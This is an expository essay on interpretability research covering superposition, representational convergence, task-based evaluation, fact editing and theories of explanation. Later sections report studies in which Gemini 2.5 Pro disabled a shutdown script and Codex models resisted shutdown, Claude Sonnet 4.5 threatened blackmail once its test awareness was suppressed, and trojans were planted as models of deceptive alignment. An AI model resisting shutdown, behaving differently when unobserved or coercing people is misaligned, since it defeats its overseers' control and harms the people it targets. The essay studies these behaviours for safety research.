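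The indirect evidence is still considerable. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition. Olah observed in 2024 that an SAE with 13 million features had found some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops there. He estimated that Claude had at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found. That would be far more features than Claude has dimensions, but the estimate assumes a separate feature for each coffee shop. This assumption is risky, because the smallest onion networks handled 270 combinations (30 possible tokens in nine positions) with a state of 48 numbers, without giving each combination its own direction.

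Within the toy model, superposition meets the standard for a law. It relates measurable quantities, its range is known, and anyone could refute it by training a network on rare, independent features and finding that it stores no more features than it has dimensions. In language models, superposition is a plausible hypothesis but has not yet been measured. Elhage's team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

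### Whether different networks learn the same things

Universality is the claim that different networks represent the world in similar ways, so researchers do not have to start again with every new model. For example, neurons that detect curves seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated image classifier.

Elhage's team used a working definition of a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. This makes universality true by definition, because anything that only one network learned would not count as a feature. The team admitted that the definition was slightly circular and did not insist on it.

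In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that a single reality lies behind the different things we see.

An image model and a language model have different neurons, so researchers cannot compare them neuron by neuron. They take pictures with captions and check whether two pictures that are close together in the image model have captions that are close together in the language model. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities. Others use only the nearest neighbours. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own caption,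 then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on CKA without being more alike. Larger models are usually wider, and in a space with many dimensions random points all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. Two unrelated sets of points then look similar simply because neither has much structure. With n pairs and d dimensions, this false similarity grows roughly as d/n, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were pairs. The neighbour measure has a chance level of

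10 / (n − 1)

which is about 1% for the 1,024 pairs they used, however wide the models are.

Deeper models are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score τ that the shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time and calculated

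corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score was below τ. If the observed score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction, which seemed to support Huh's team, but 0.45 after it. The other measures of overall similarity also lost their trend, while the neighbour measure's correlation stayed at about 0.85. They found the same contrast between the measures when they compared language models with models trained on video, although the smaller video models did not align well with language models of any size.

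The models matched on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them. For example, three points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same order of neighbours as three points at 0, 2 and 10, but very different distances. Gröger's team therefore propose a weaker claim, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. Their correction shows that the earlier evidence for overall convergence was mostly an artefact, but it cannot show that there is no such convergence.

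It is also unclear whether the contrast is between neighbours and the overall pattern. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The neighbour measure uses only the identity of the nearest points, whereas CKA depends on how similar the points are. A measure of the overall pattern that used only rankings might therefore show convergence.

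None of these measures compares individual features. Two networks could both place a photograph of a spaniel near one of a terrier, even if only one has a feature for floppy ears. Shared neighbours are therefore weak evidence that a circuit found in one model exists in another. The onion networks are a clear exception to the universality of features, since networks of the same type learned the same task but represented it differently depending on their size.

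Universality is therefore a statistical tendency. A correlation of 0.85 across many pairs of models is strong, but it does not predict how much two particular models will agree, or on which concepts. One could refute it by showing that neighbour agreement stops rising with capability among new models that share little training data. To make it a law, someone would have to calculate the agreement between two networks in advance from their sizes and training data.

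## Interpretability as engineering: tools judged by tasks

Researchers who treat interpretability as engineering judge each tool by what people can do with it. For example, someone who wants to stop one chatbot from lying needs a method that works on that chatbot, even if it reveals no law that holds for every neural network, and some way to tell whether it works better than the alternatives.

### Casper's argument

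Stephen Casper made an early case for this standard in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts he published in 2023 as a doctoral student at MIT. He wrote that almost every plan for making AI safe gave interpretability some role, but that a large gap separated the research from its engineering applications. He used a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier to argue that a difficult or interesting method deserves no extra credit over an easy one. He also listed useful results that researchers had achieved without analysing circuits, and asked readers how excited they would be if the same results had come from circuit analysis.

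In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Casper gave several reasons for shifting effort towards engineering. Powerful AI systems might arrive soon, and people would need working tools to evaluate them. Most interpretability researchers concerned with safety were already pursuing basic understanding, so he wanted a better balance between the two. He also thought that researchers can use real tasks and benchmarks to check whether they are making progress. Someone who explores a network out of interest may learn a lot, but cannot tell whether the knowledge is useful until somebody applies it.

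Filan asked whether a general theory of deep learning might serve the same purpose. Casper had no argument against the idea, but he said that deep learning had advanced mostly by experiment, and that people had been making similar promises about the basic science of interpretability since about 2017 without remarkable results. This was a fair description of interpretability but less so of the theory of training, which had produced the μP method for choosing learning rates the year before.

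### Finding planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have rarely found bugs that nobody knew about. They think this is partly because many tools analyse a network on a particular dataset, and so reveal only features that the user thought to include in it.

Their benchmark uses trojans, which are flaws that someone plants in a network through its training data. Suppose someone adds a small purple star to 1,000 training photographs and labels them "frog". The network learns to call almost anything with a purple star a frog, and otherwise behaves normally. An ordinary test set contains no purple stars, so it doesn't reveal the flaw. The researchers planted the trojan themselves, so they can check whether a tool leads its user to the star.

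Casper's team tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and 9 feature synthesis methods, which generate images that a network responds to strongly. If a purple star makes a network call a photograph a frog, an attribution method can highlight the star only in a photograph that contains one. Anyone with such a photograph can already see that the network calls it a frog. A synthesis method can work without one, because a user can ask for an image that the network confidently calls a frog and check it for purple stars.

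*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that combining methods worked better than any single method. Style trojans, which are triggered by the look of the whole image rather than an object in it, were the hardest to find. The competition offered $8,000 in prizes for improvements.

Casper chose trojans partly because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once something triggers it. In both cases, researchers need to find out what a network will do on inputs that nobody thought to test. A trojan's trigger, such as a purple star, is easy to recognise once it appears, but a deceptive model's trigger might be a judgment like "nobody is checking this code", which would be hard to spot in any generated image or text.

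Casper also thinks that being able to exploit a network is good evidence of understanding it. Filan gave the example of colleagues who trained a program to beat the best Go-playing AI systems. A beginner could beat this program after a day or two of lessons, but it beat those systems by exploiting a weakness in how they played. Decent human players could study its games and copy the strategy, which suggests that they had learned something true about the systems they beat.

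Judging a tool by how readable its output is could miss features that a network uses but people cannot recognise. Casper described an experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The researchers made tiny changes to images so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then relabelled the dog "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. But a new network trained on these images could classify ordinary ones, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about cats that people did not recognise.

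### From a final goal to a proxy task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and thanked Casper among the people who had argued for it earlier. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, earlier that year, reported that Nanda no longer saw a path to the team's original aim of deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

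The team's final goal is for artificial general intelligence to go well, which is too distant to guide an experiment. They therefore choose a smaller goal that would clearly help, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task for it. For example, they want to know whether future models will behave well. They cannot learn this from tests if models act differently when they recognise a test, so the North Star is to stop models from doing so. The proxy task is to remove this difference in a current model that behaves differently under testing.

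On this view, a proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince you that you had come closer to the North Star. Reducing the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails this test.

Once they have a task, they try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. They turn to complicated methods only if these fail. Complicated methods add code, settings to tune and places for bugs, which is a serious problem when every experiment on a large model is slow and expensive. Whether a method is simple depends on what a researcher already has. For someone with a trained transcoder, drawing an attribution graph is easy to try.

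Two researchers they supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, worked this way. Sometimes every example in a training set contains a misleading cue, such as a hint that the model is in training, and developers cannot remove it. Casademunt and Juang's proxy task was to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the activation directions for the unwanted concept during training. This method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

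### Curiosity with a deadline

Nanda's team also support projects that start from curiosity, within limits. They advise researchers to begin in a setting that resembles future AI systems, such as long chains of reasoning or real cases of deception. They exclude toy models and tiny language models like GPT-2 Small, because findings there may be quirks of the small model. Projects on such models can still be worthwhile, but they need a stronger justification. This standard would count against much of the evidence for superposition, which comes from toy networks.

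Researchers then explore freely for a fixed period, which the team try to keep to two weeks. Every few days they review what they have learned. At the end they look for a proxy task that could show their insight is real. If they cannot find one after a serious attempt, they should usually drop the idea or extend the deadline once.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project on reasoning models went roughly like this. Developers take a base model, which only predicts text, and train it further to reason at length before answering. The two researchers wanted to know what the extra training had taught it. At each token they measured how far the two models' predictions differed with

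D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to the word w, and q(w) is the base model's. If the models agree, D is 0. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5, the base model gives it 0.01, and we treat every other word as a single word, then D is about 1.6.

The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back to correct a mistake. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it corrected itself reasonably well, so they guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To check, they let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which they triggered with a steering vector. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this task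 in advance, but it was a real test of their idea because it could have failed.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Subtracting a direction for test awareness raised the model's measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. More realistic tests might also have helped, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

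Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the method as taking the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". In symbols,

v = h(test) − h(real user)

h′ = h − αv

where h is an activation, v is the steering vector and α sets how much of it to subtract. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels. For example, if the activations are (5, 2, 1) and (5, 0, 1), then v is (0, 2, 0). Subtracting it once from (4, 2, 3) gives (4, 0, 3).

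The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this, but here the SAEs did no better.

The 8% may not be how often Claude would misbehave with real users, because the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it directly caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team do not believe this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the same vector in ordinary conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the model behaved worse, subtracting the vector would be doing more than removing its suspicion of a test.

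Several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Perhaps they removed only the comments and not the suspicion, or perhaps the vectors that did lead to blackmail added something harmful. The choice of vector matters, because a researcher who tried twenty and kept the one that produced the worst behaviour could make a harmless model look dangerous. Lindsey's team think researchers should optimise vectors only for suppressing awareness of the test, not for producing misalignment.

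A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues with the Jacobian lens also led this model to threaten blackmail at times, which makes a fluke less likely. Together, the results are good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence for any other particular figure.

### A puzzle solved by rewording the prompt

In its own study, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal. Partway through, the model received notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. It sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, which looks like an attempt at self-preservation.

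Methods that examine activations take a lot of compute on such a large model, so the team started by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, since shutting down would leave the problems unfinished. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

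This result was useful and took little effort to get, and the prediction could have failed. But it rules out only a strong drive to avoid shutdown, since a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firm instruction. A better test would be to promise the model that another model will finish the problems. A model that cared only about getting them finished would then have no reason to resist, but one that wanted to stay on still would. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could not examine those models, but guess that training on coding tasks makes them treat the script as a puzzle.

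Mechanistic interpretability usually means using a model's internals to understand it, and neither case fits that definition. Anthropic's researchers used Claude's internals mainly to control it, while the DeepMind team understood Gemini's behaviour without looking inside. The DeepMind team accept this, and now count both kinds of work as within their scope. They used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous, but now believe that either approach can mislead.

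### Autoencoders against simpler tools

Comparing SAEs with simpler tools was what changed the DeepMind team's mind about them. One comparison involved probes. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in an activation, whereas a sparse SAE probe uses only a few of the dictionary's features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where k is small. A person can read the labels of these k features and see what the probe relies on. The team's hope that such probes would cope better with unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false, presumably rested on their having less room to pick up accidental patterns. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

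In his talk, Nanda said the better tool depends on whether researchers already know what they are looking for. If they know the concept, they can collect examples of it, and steering vectors and linear probes built from those examples beat SAEs. This makes sense because a probe is trained on examples labeled for the concept, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without information about how it will be used. If researchers do not know what is going on, they have no examples to collect, and SAEs are good for generating ideas.

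In at least one exception, Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for detecting personal information such as names and addresses, though not when all the data was in English. Results on a few tasks don't show that SAEs will always lose. But they make it much harder to justify an SAE by the quality of its reconstruction, since its advocates can now choose a task where it should win and test it.

Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso's study of hallucination is an example of the use in which SAEs do well. They found some features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about, and others that seemed to be active only for those it did not. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about things it did not know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many steering vectors would disrupt a model's answers, so the effect alone is not impressive. It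 is more convincing here because the search for the features did not use information about whether the model refused to answer.

### How a proxy can mislead

A proxy task can stop tracking the goal once people optimize for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do extremely well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. Similarly, a tool tuned to find small patches could score well on the trojan benchmark and still miss style trojans.

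The team recommend that researchers regularly look for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star, try their methods on different data, and change the task when necessary. Some subjects have no good proxy yet. The team think detecting deception in future models that reason in numbers instead of words is important, but they would usually wait for better examples before studying it.

This reply is sensible, but it gives up some of the objectivity that made tasks attractive. A score can show that one method beats another at a task, but deciding whether the task still represents the real goal takes judgment, and the researchers who have spent months on the task may not be the best judges.

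### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the comment about Newton and Darwin under the DeepMind post. A commenter on an earlier post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, similarly argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. Ngo wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let researchers know in advance that a safety method will work.

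Rohin Shah, whose advice the team credit in their post, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo calls engineering. He added that Ngo's category includes much of what most people would call science.

In their post, the team concede that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They still think researchers currently do too much of it because they enjoy it. They defend the two-week limit as a regular check on progress, and would allow more time in areas where results take longer.

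A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and it takes 25 weeks to prove itself. Someone who sees every idea through finds

0.1 / 25 = 0.004 good ideas per week

Now suppose someone else drops any idea that shows no promise after two weeks. Let q be the chance that a good idea shows promise by then, and assume that bad ideas never do. This person finds

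0.1q / (2 + 0.1q × 23) good ideas per week

If q is 0.5, the answer is about 0.016, four times as many as from seeing everything through. If q is 0.05, it is about 0.0024, which is worse. The two policies are equal when q is about 0.09, so the deadline is a good policy unless good ideas almost never look promising early. Ngo could reply that the most important ideas almost never do, and that one of them may be worth more than dozens of ordinary successes. Nobody has measured q for interpretability research.

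### Lindsey's looser method

Jack Lindsey's team work differently, although the DeepMind team's favourite example is one of their results. They start with an interesting question or behaviour and try features, probes, steering and anything else until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey also supervised a project led by Christina Lu that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a definite goal before finding that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to track this character. This finding gave them their first definite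 task, which was to see whether holding the model at a high value on that direction would make it harder to manipulate.

Nanda's team agree that a proxy task chosen at the start might have led Lu's project nowhere. They attribute the project's success partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, where much is still unexplored, and they doubt that most researchers have these advantages.

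The Sonnet case therefore supports trying simple methods and checking an idea against a result that matters, but not choosing the proxy task first, because Lindsey's team did not do that. The better evidence for choosing the task first is the team's own experience with SAEs, where they learned little until they had tasks.

### Whether understanding gets squeezed out

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that the approach judges projects both by whether they teach people how a model works and by whether they improve some measure. Looking inside models takes extra work, but under this approach researchers who do it must compete with people who only change the prompt. The post predicts that improving a measure will replace understanding as the standard, and that the surviving projects will be those that beat a baseline, whether or not they taught anyone how a model works.

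Its example is a recent method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The method's creators warn that the describing model might infer things that the activations do not contain. Its descriptions could then help with a task while giving a false account of how the other model works. The post expresses doubt that such descriptions will help with safety in the long run if they can be wrong about what a model is thinking.

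The DeepMind team have a partial answer. A task can be about understanding, as when researchers try to discover a goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or it can be to predict what an intervention will do. The team require comparison with baselines mainly when someone claims to have a better method. If the aim is to explain something, a prediction that could fail may be enough. Their study of Gemini's shutdown behaviour made such a prediction without outperforming another method.

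But they add that the explanation itself has to matter for safety. They say that most discoveries about present models, even those about hallucination, matter mainly as evidence for the methods that produced them. On this view, the planned rhyme matters mostly because it shows that attribution graphs can reveal things researchers didn't expect. A biologist would find that a strange reason to value it. So the objection is right that the approach leaves less room for understanding for its own sake, but the team chose this deliberately.

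A newer proposal, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, suggests training specialised AI assistants to understand other models, and lists "grounded measures of progress" as one advantage. If this worked, an assistant might answer every question about a model correctly without its users understanding the model any better. An engineer could still count this as a success, as long as there was some independent way to check the answers.

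### What an engineer would accept

In this framing, progress means that people can do something new with a model, or can do something they already could more reliably or with fewer resources. Discovering a new circuit counts as progress only if it leads to such an improvement or shows that a method for achieving one works. Showing that a popular tool performs worse than a simple one also counts, because it saves other researchers time. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that success stories are multiplying but that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. The best reply to such reactions is probably a tool that clearly beats the alternatives on a task outsiders care about.

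To be rigorous, researchers should compare their method with the strongest simple baseline, tune both equally, and test both on data that neither has seen. They should also check whether success could have a cause other than the intended one. For steering, this includes checking that the vector does not simply make the model worse. The engineering framing allows complicated methods, and the DeepMind team say they would welcome one that verifiably works.

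A satisfying result does not have to explain everything. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is still worth having as one of several safeguards, even though it cannot give high confidence alone. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10%, so a fairly poor probe halves the number that get through. If the probe misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. An engineer would therefore want to know which models each method misses, and might well prefer a weaker probe that catches what the tests do not.

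## Description, prediction and control as tests of understanding

A probe that catches deceptive models would be worth having even if nobody knew why it worked. Most interpretability researchers also want to understand the networks they study, and they need some way to tell whether they do. They rely mainly on three tests:

- Description: can someone state correctly what is inside the network, such as which features are active and how they affect one another?
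- Prediction: can someone say in advance what the network will do on new inputs?
- Control: can someone act on part of the network and get the change in behaviour they intended, without disturbing much else?

Researchers mostly use case studies for description, laws for prediction and tools for control. All three are reasonable tests of understanding, but people can pass any of them without understanding the network.

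### Passing the tests without understanding

Suppose a laboratory copies a chatbot's weights to a second computer and runs the copy a minute ahead of the original. If both computers pick words in the same way, the laboratory can predict every answer without knowing how the chatbot works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies, which people can trust only because of the oracle's record. Their comparison is about what a network predicts about the world, such as which stock will rise, but it also fits predictions about the network.

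A stricter test could require the prediction to take much less computation than the network itself, but passing it still wouldn't require understanding the network. Developers can train a small network to imitate a large one, and if the imitation is good, they can predict the large network's outputs with little computation without anyone understanding either network. Scaling laws take even less computation, and they forecast a model's loss without describing any mechanism inside it.

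Control is possible by trial and error. Imagine someone who adds random directions to a chatbot's activations, one after another, until one makes it more polite. If one direction in 10,000 has this effect, the chance of finding at least one in 50,000 tries is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993

This person can now make the chatbot polite whenever they like, but does not know what the direction represents or whether it will work in Finnish. Researchers usually have better reasons for choosing a steering vector. Anthropic's researchers, for example, built one for test awareness from contrasting prompts.

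Description is the easiest test to pass, because anyone with the weights can print them. At 500 numbers to a page, a model with 7 billion weights would fill 14 million pages. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses a similar case, the "straightforward explanation", which records every calculation the network performs on one input. The record is accurate, shows each step from cause to effect, and amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. But it doesn't compress anything, and it doesn't help us predict what the network will do with the next input.

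Someone with the weights and a computer can describe a network by printing it, predict its answers by running it, and control it by retraining it until its behaviour changes. Passing all three tests is therefore not enough to show understanding. Philosophers of science have long argued about what else understanding requires.

### Hempel on explanation and prediction

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument whose premises are true and include at least one law of nature, and whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. For example, one can deduce the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's current position and velocity.

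Hempel thought such an argument helps us understand an event by showing that it "was to be expected". On this view, explaining and predicting are nearly the same. *Covering Law Explanation*, a set of study notes, summarises his position as the claim that "an explanation is a prediction made after the fact".

Hempel's theory separates explanation from description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species accurately without explaining anything of interest to a biologist. A dictionary that labels each of a million features in a model could likewise describe the model without explaining it.

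Hempel's requirement of a law is harder to apply to case studies. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that someone can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that their knee hitting the desk caused it, without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that the word "caused" implies some regularity linking such knocks to such spills. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also mentions no law. But anyone who says the Texas features caused the answer should also predict that suppressing them would affect the model's answers to other prompts that depend on the state.

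A well-known puzzle shows what Hempel's theory leaves out. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole's shadow is as long as the pole is high. From a shadow of 10 metres and the laws of optics, one can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. The deduction is correct, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

### Woodward on what would have happened

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. Sawing 2 metres off the pole would shorten its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on it would not change the pole's height. The height therefore explains the shadow, and not the other way round.

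The two-neuron example of a misleading intervention had the same asymmetry. The activation of the neuron that tracks the subject's number perfectly predicts the verb form, but changing that neuron doesn't change the verb, because nothing later in the network uses it.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* holds, much as Woodward does, that understanding something consists of knowing how things depend on one another, and that people show this knowledge by correctly inferring what would happen if something changed. This is why Williams and colleagues, who cite Woodward, count support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations.

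The person with the polite chatbot knows only one such fact, what happens when they turn the dial. But the laboratory with the exact copy can answer any such question by changing the copy and running it, so Woodward's requirement doesn't rule out the copy.

### De Regt on understanding as a skill

In *Scientific Understanding: Truth or Dare?*, the philosopher Henk de Regt identifies understanding with a scientist's skill in using a theory to predict what a system will do. He considers a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations".

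A reader of the Dallas graph can expect that suppressing the Texas features will make the model name a capital other than Austin, and can see why without doing any arithmetic. To make the same prediction, the laboratory with the copy has to run it, and the owner of the 14 million pages has to work through the multiplications.

De Regt also denies that understanding requires a true theory. He argues that if it did, we might have to conclude that scientists understand very little in practice, since so many of their theories are not strictly true. Requiring strict truth would also rule out every attribution graph, since the graphs describe an approximation of the network.

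In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that just-so stories could meet his conditions, since they can be easy to use, fit the observations and contain no contradictions. Interpretability researchers have run into this problem. Ameisen's team labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5", which was easy to reason with and fitted ordinary text but was wrong. De Regt's conditions are therefore useful for excluding copies and printouts, but they need to be combined with tests on inputs that researchers did not use to come up with the explanation.

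### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a researcher who knows where a network stores a fact should change the fact there. The tests used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

To find a fact, they used a method called causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had introduced. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy sentence again but restore the original output of a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

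effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy))

If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry information about the fact.

To edit a fact, they used Meng and colleagues' method ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. For example, the model might place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by

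score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the score is about 0.95.

Hase's team took 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and edited each at nine layers. If the tracing effect showed where to edit, edits should have worked better in layers where it was large. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

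These figures partly reflect how well ROME worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict. The high figure for the choice of layer probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. The team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, yet the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points to that. The result also held for a second model, a second dataset and a second method of locating facts, and whether the team judged an edit by the original sentence, by paraphrases, or by whether it left similar facts alone.

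The strongest link appeared in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite the noise. Even in that task, ignoring the tracing results and editing an early or middle layer worked better.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to the information passed on by earlier ones. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this idea, and they point out that it would be surprising, since rearranging a model's layers usually breaks it. They also caution that they studied only simple facts in short English prompts, and models no larger than GPT-J.

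They conclude that tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can change the model's output about it. The tracing results may therefore be correct as a description.

This is a problem for the many studies that check a location by intervening there. A researcher who traced a fact to layer 17 and edited only that layer would see the edit succeed and might conclude that the location was right, but the same edit would have succeeded at layer 5. To test the location, they also need to intervene where their account predicts no effect. Lindsey's team did this by changing the planned rhyme at every token, not only at the line break.

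### Scoring descriptions by prediction

Another way to combine description and prediction is to score a description by the predictions it allows. Heap's team scored descriptions of features by how well they predicted where the features were active. On the largest model, the scores barely differed between trained and random networks.

A description can also score well because of the passages chosen to test it. If a feature is active on one word in a thousand, the description "never active" is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by testing on equal numbers of active and inactive examples, where the same description is right only 50% of the time.

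A description that is too broad can score well even on a balanced set of examples. Someone might, for example, describe a feature that responds only to Texas law as "anything about Texas". If they test this description on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and none of the random passages mentions Texas, it scores 100%. To expose the mistake, they would have to include passages about other Texan topics, such as cooking or football.

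Even a perfect score measures only how well a description predicts when a feature activates, not what the feature does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2024 finding by Braun and colleagues that some sparse autoencoder features help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's later behaviour. A description could predict such a feature's activity perfectly even though removing the feature would barely change the model's behaviour.

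In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that activations represent something:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property, so a probe can detect it.
- Use: the model performs worse at the relevant task if someone removes that information.
- Misrepresentation: someone can insert the information where it doesn't belong and make the model mistake one thing for another in a predictable way.

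A score for predicting activations is evidence only about the first condition. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model is evidence about the third, because the model then gave the number of legs an ant has. The experiment also combined description, prediction and control on a single concept, since the researchers named a direction, expected a particular wrong answer and produced it by intervening.

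### Searching for a planted flaw

The trial Amodei described, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it, is another test of description. As with planted trojans, the organisers know the answer, so they can check whether an explanation is right or only sounds right. This is a big advantage over most case studies, in which the researchers who propose a mechanism also decide whether they have found it.

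Guessing is also unlikely to succeed. If there are 50 plausible flaws, a team that names one at random will be right 2% of the time, and a team that names three will be right 6% of the time. A printout of the weights doesn't help, and an exact copy of the model helps only if the team thinks of the right question to ask it.

However, a team might find the flaw without understanding how the model works, by chatting with the model or searching its training data. To learn what interpretability tools contribute, organisers would have to give them to some teams and not to others, with enough teams and models to compare. Finding the flaw also doesn't show that a team can remove it or predict when it will appear.

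### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to combine such criteria in a single framework. They begin with studies by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues of how networks solve the same algorithmic task. Each group proposed a mechanism that appeared valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Without agreed criteria, researchers could only suspend judgment or follow their own preferences.

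The framework's first test is whether an explanation is valid mechanistic interpretability. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, give an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. Someone who predicts high ice cream sales from reports of shark attacks may be right, since both rise in hot weather, but they haven't given a chain of causes.

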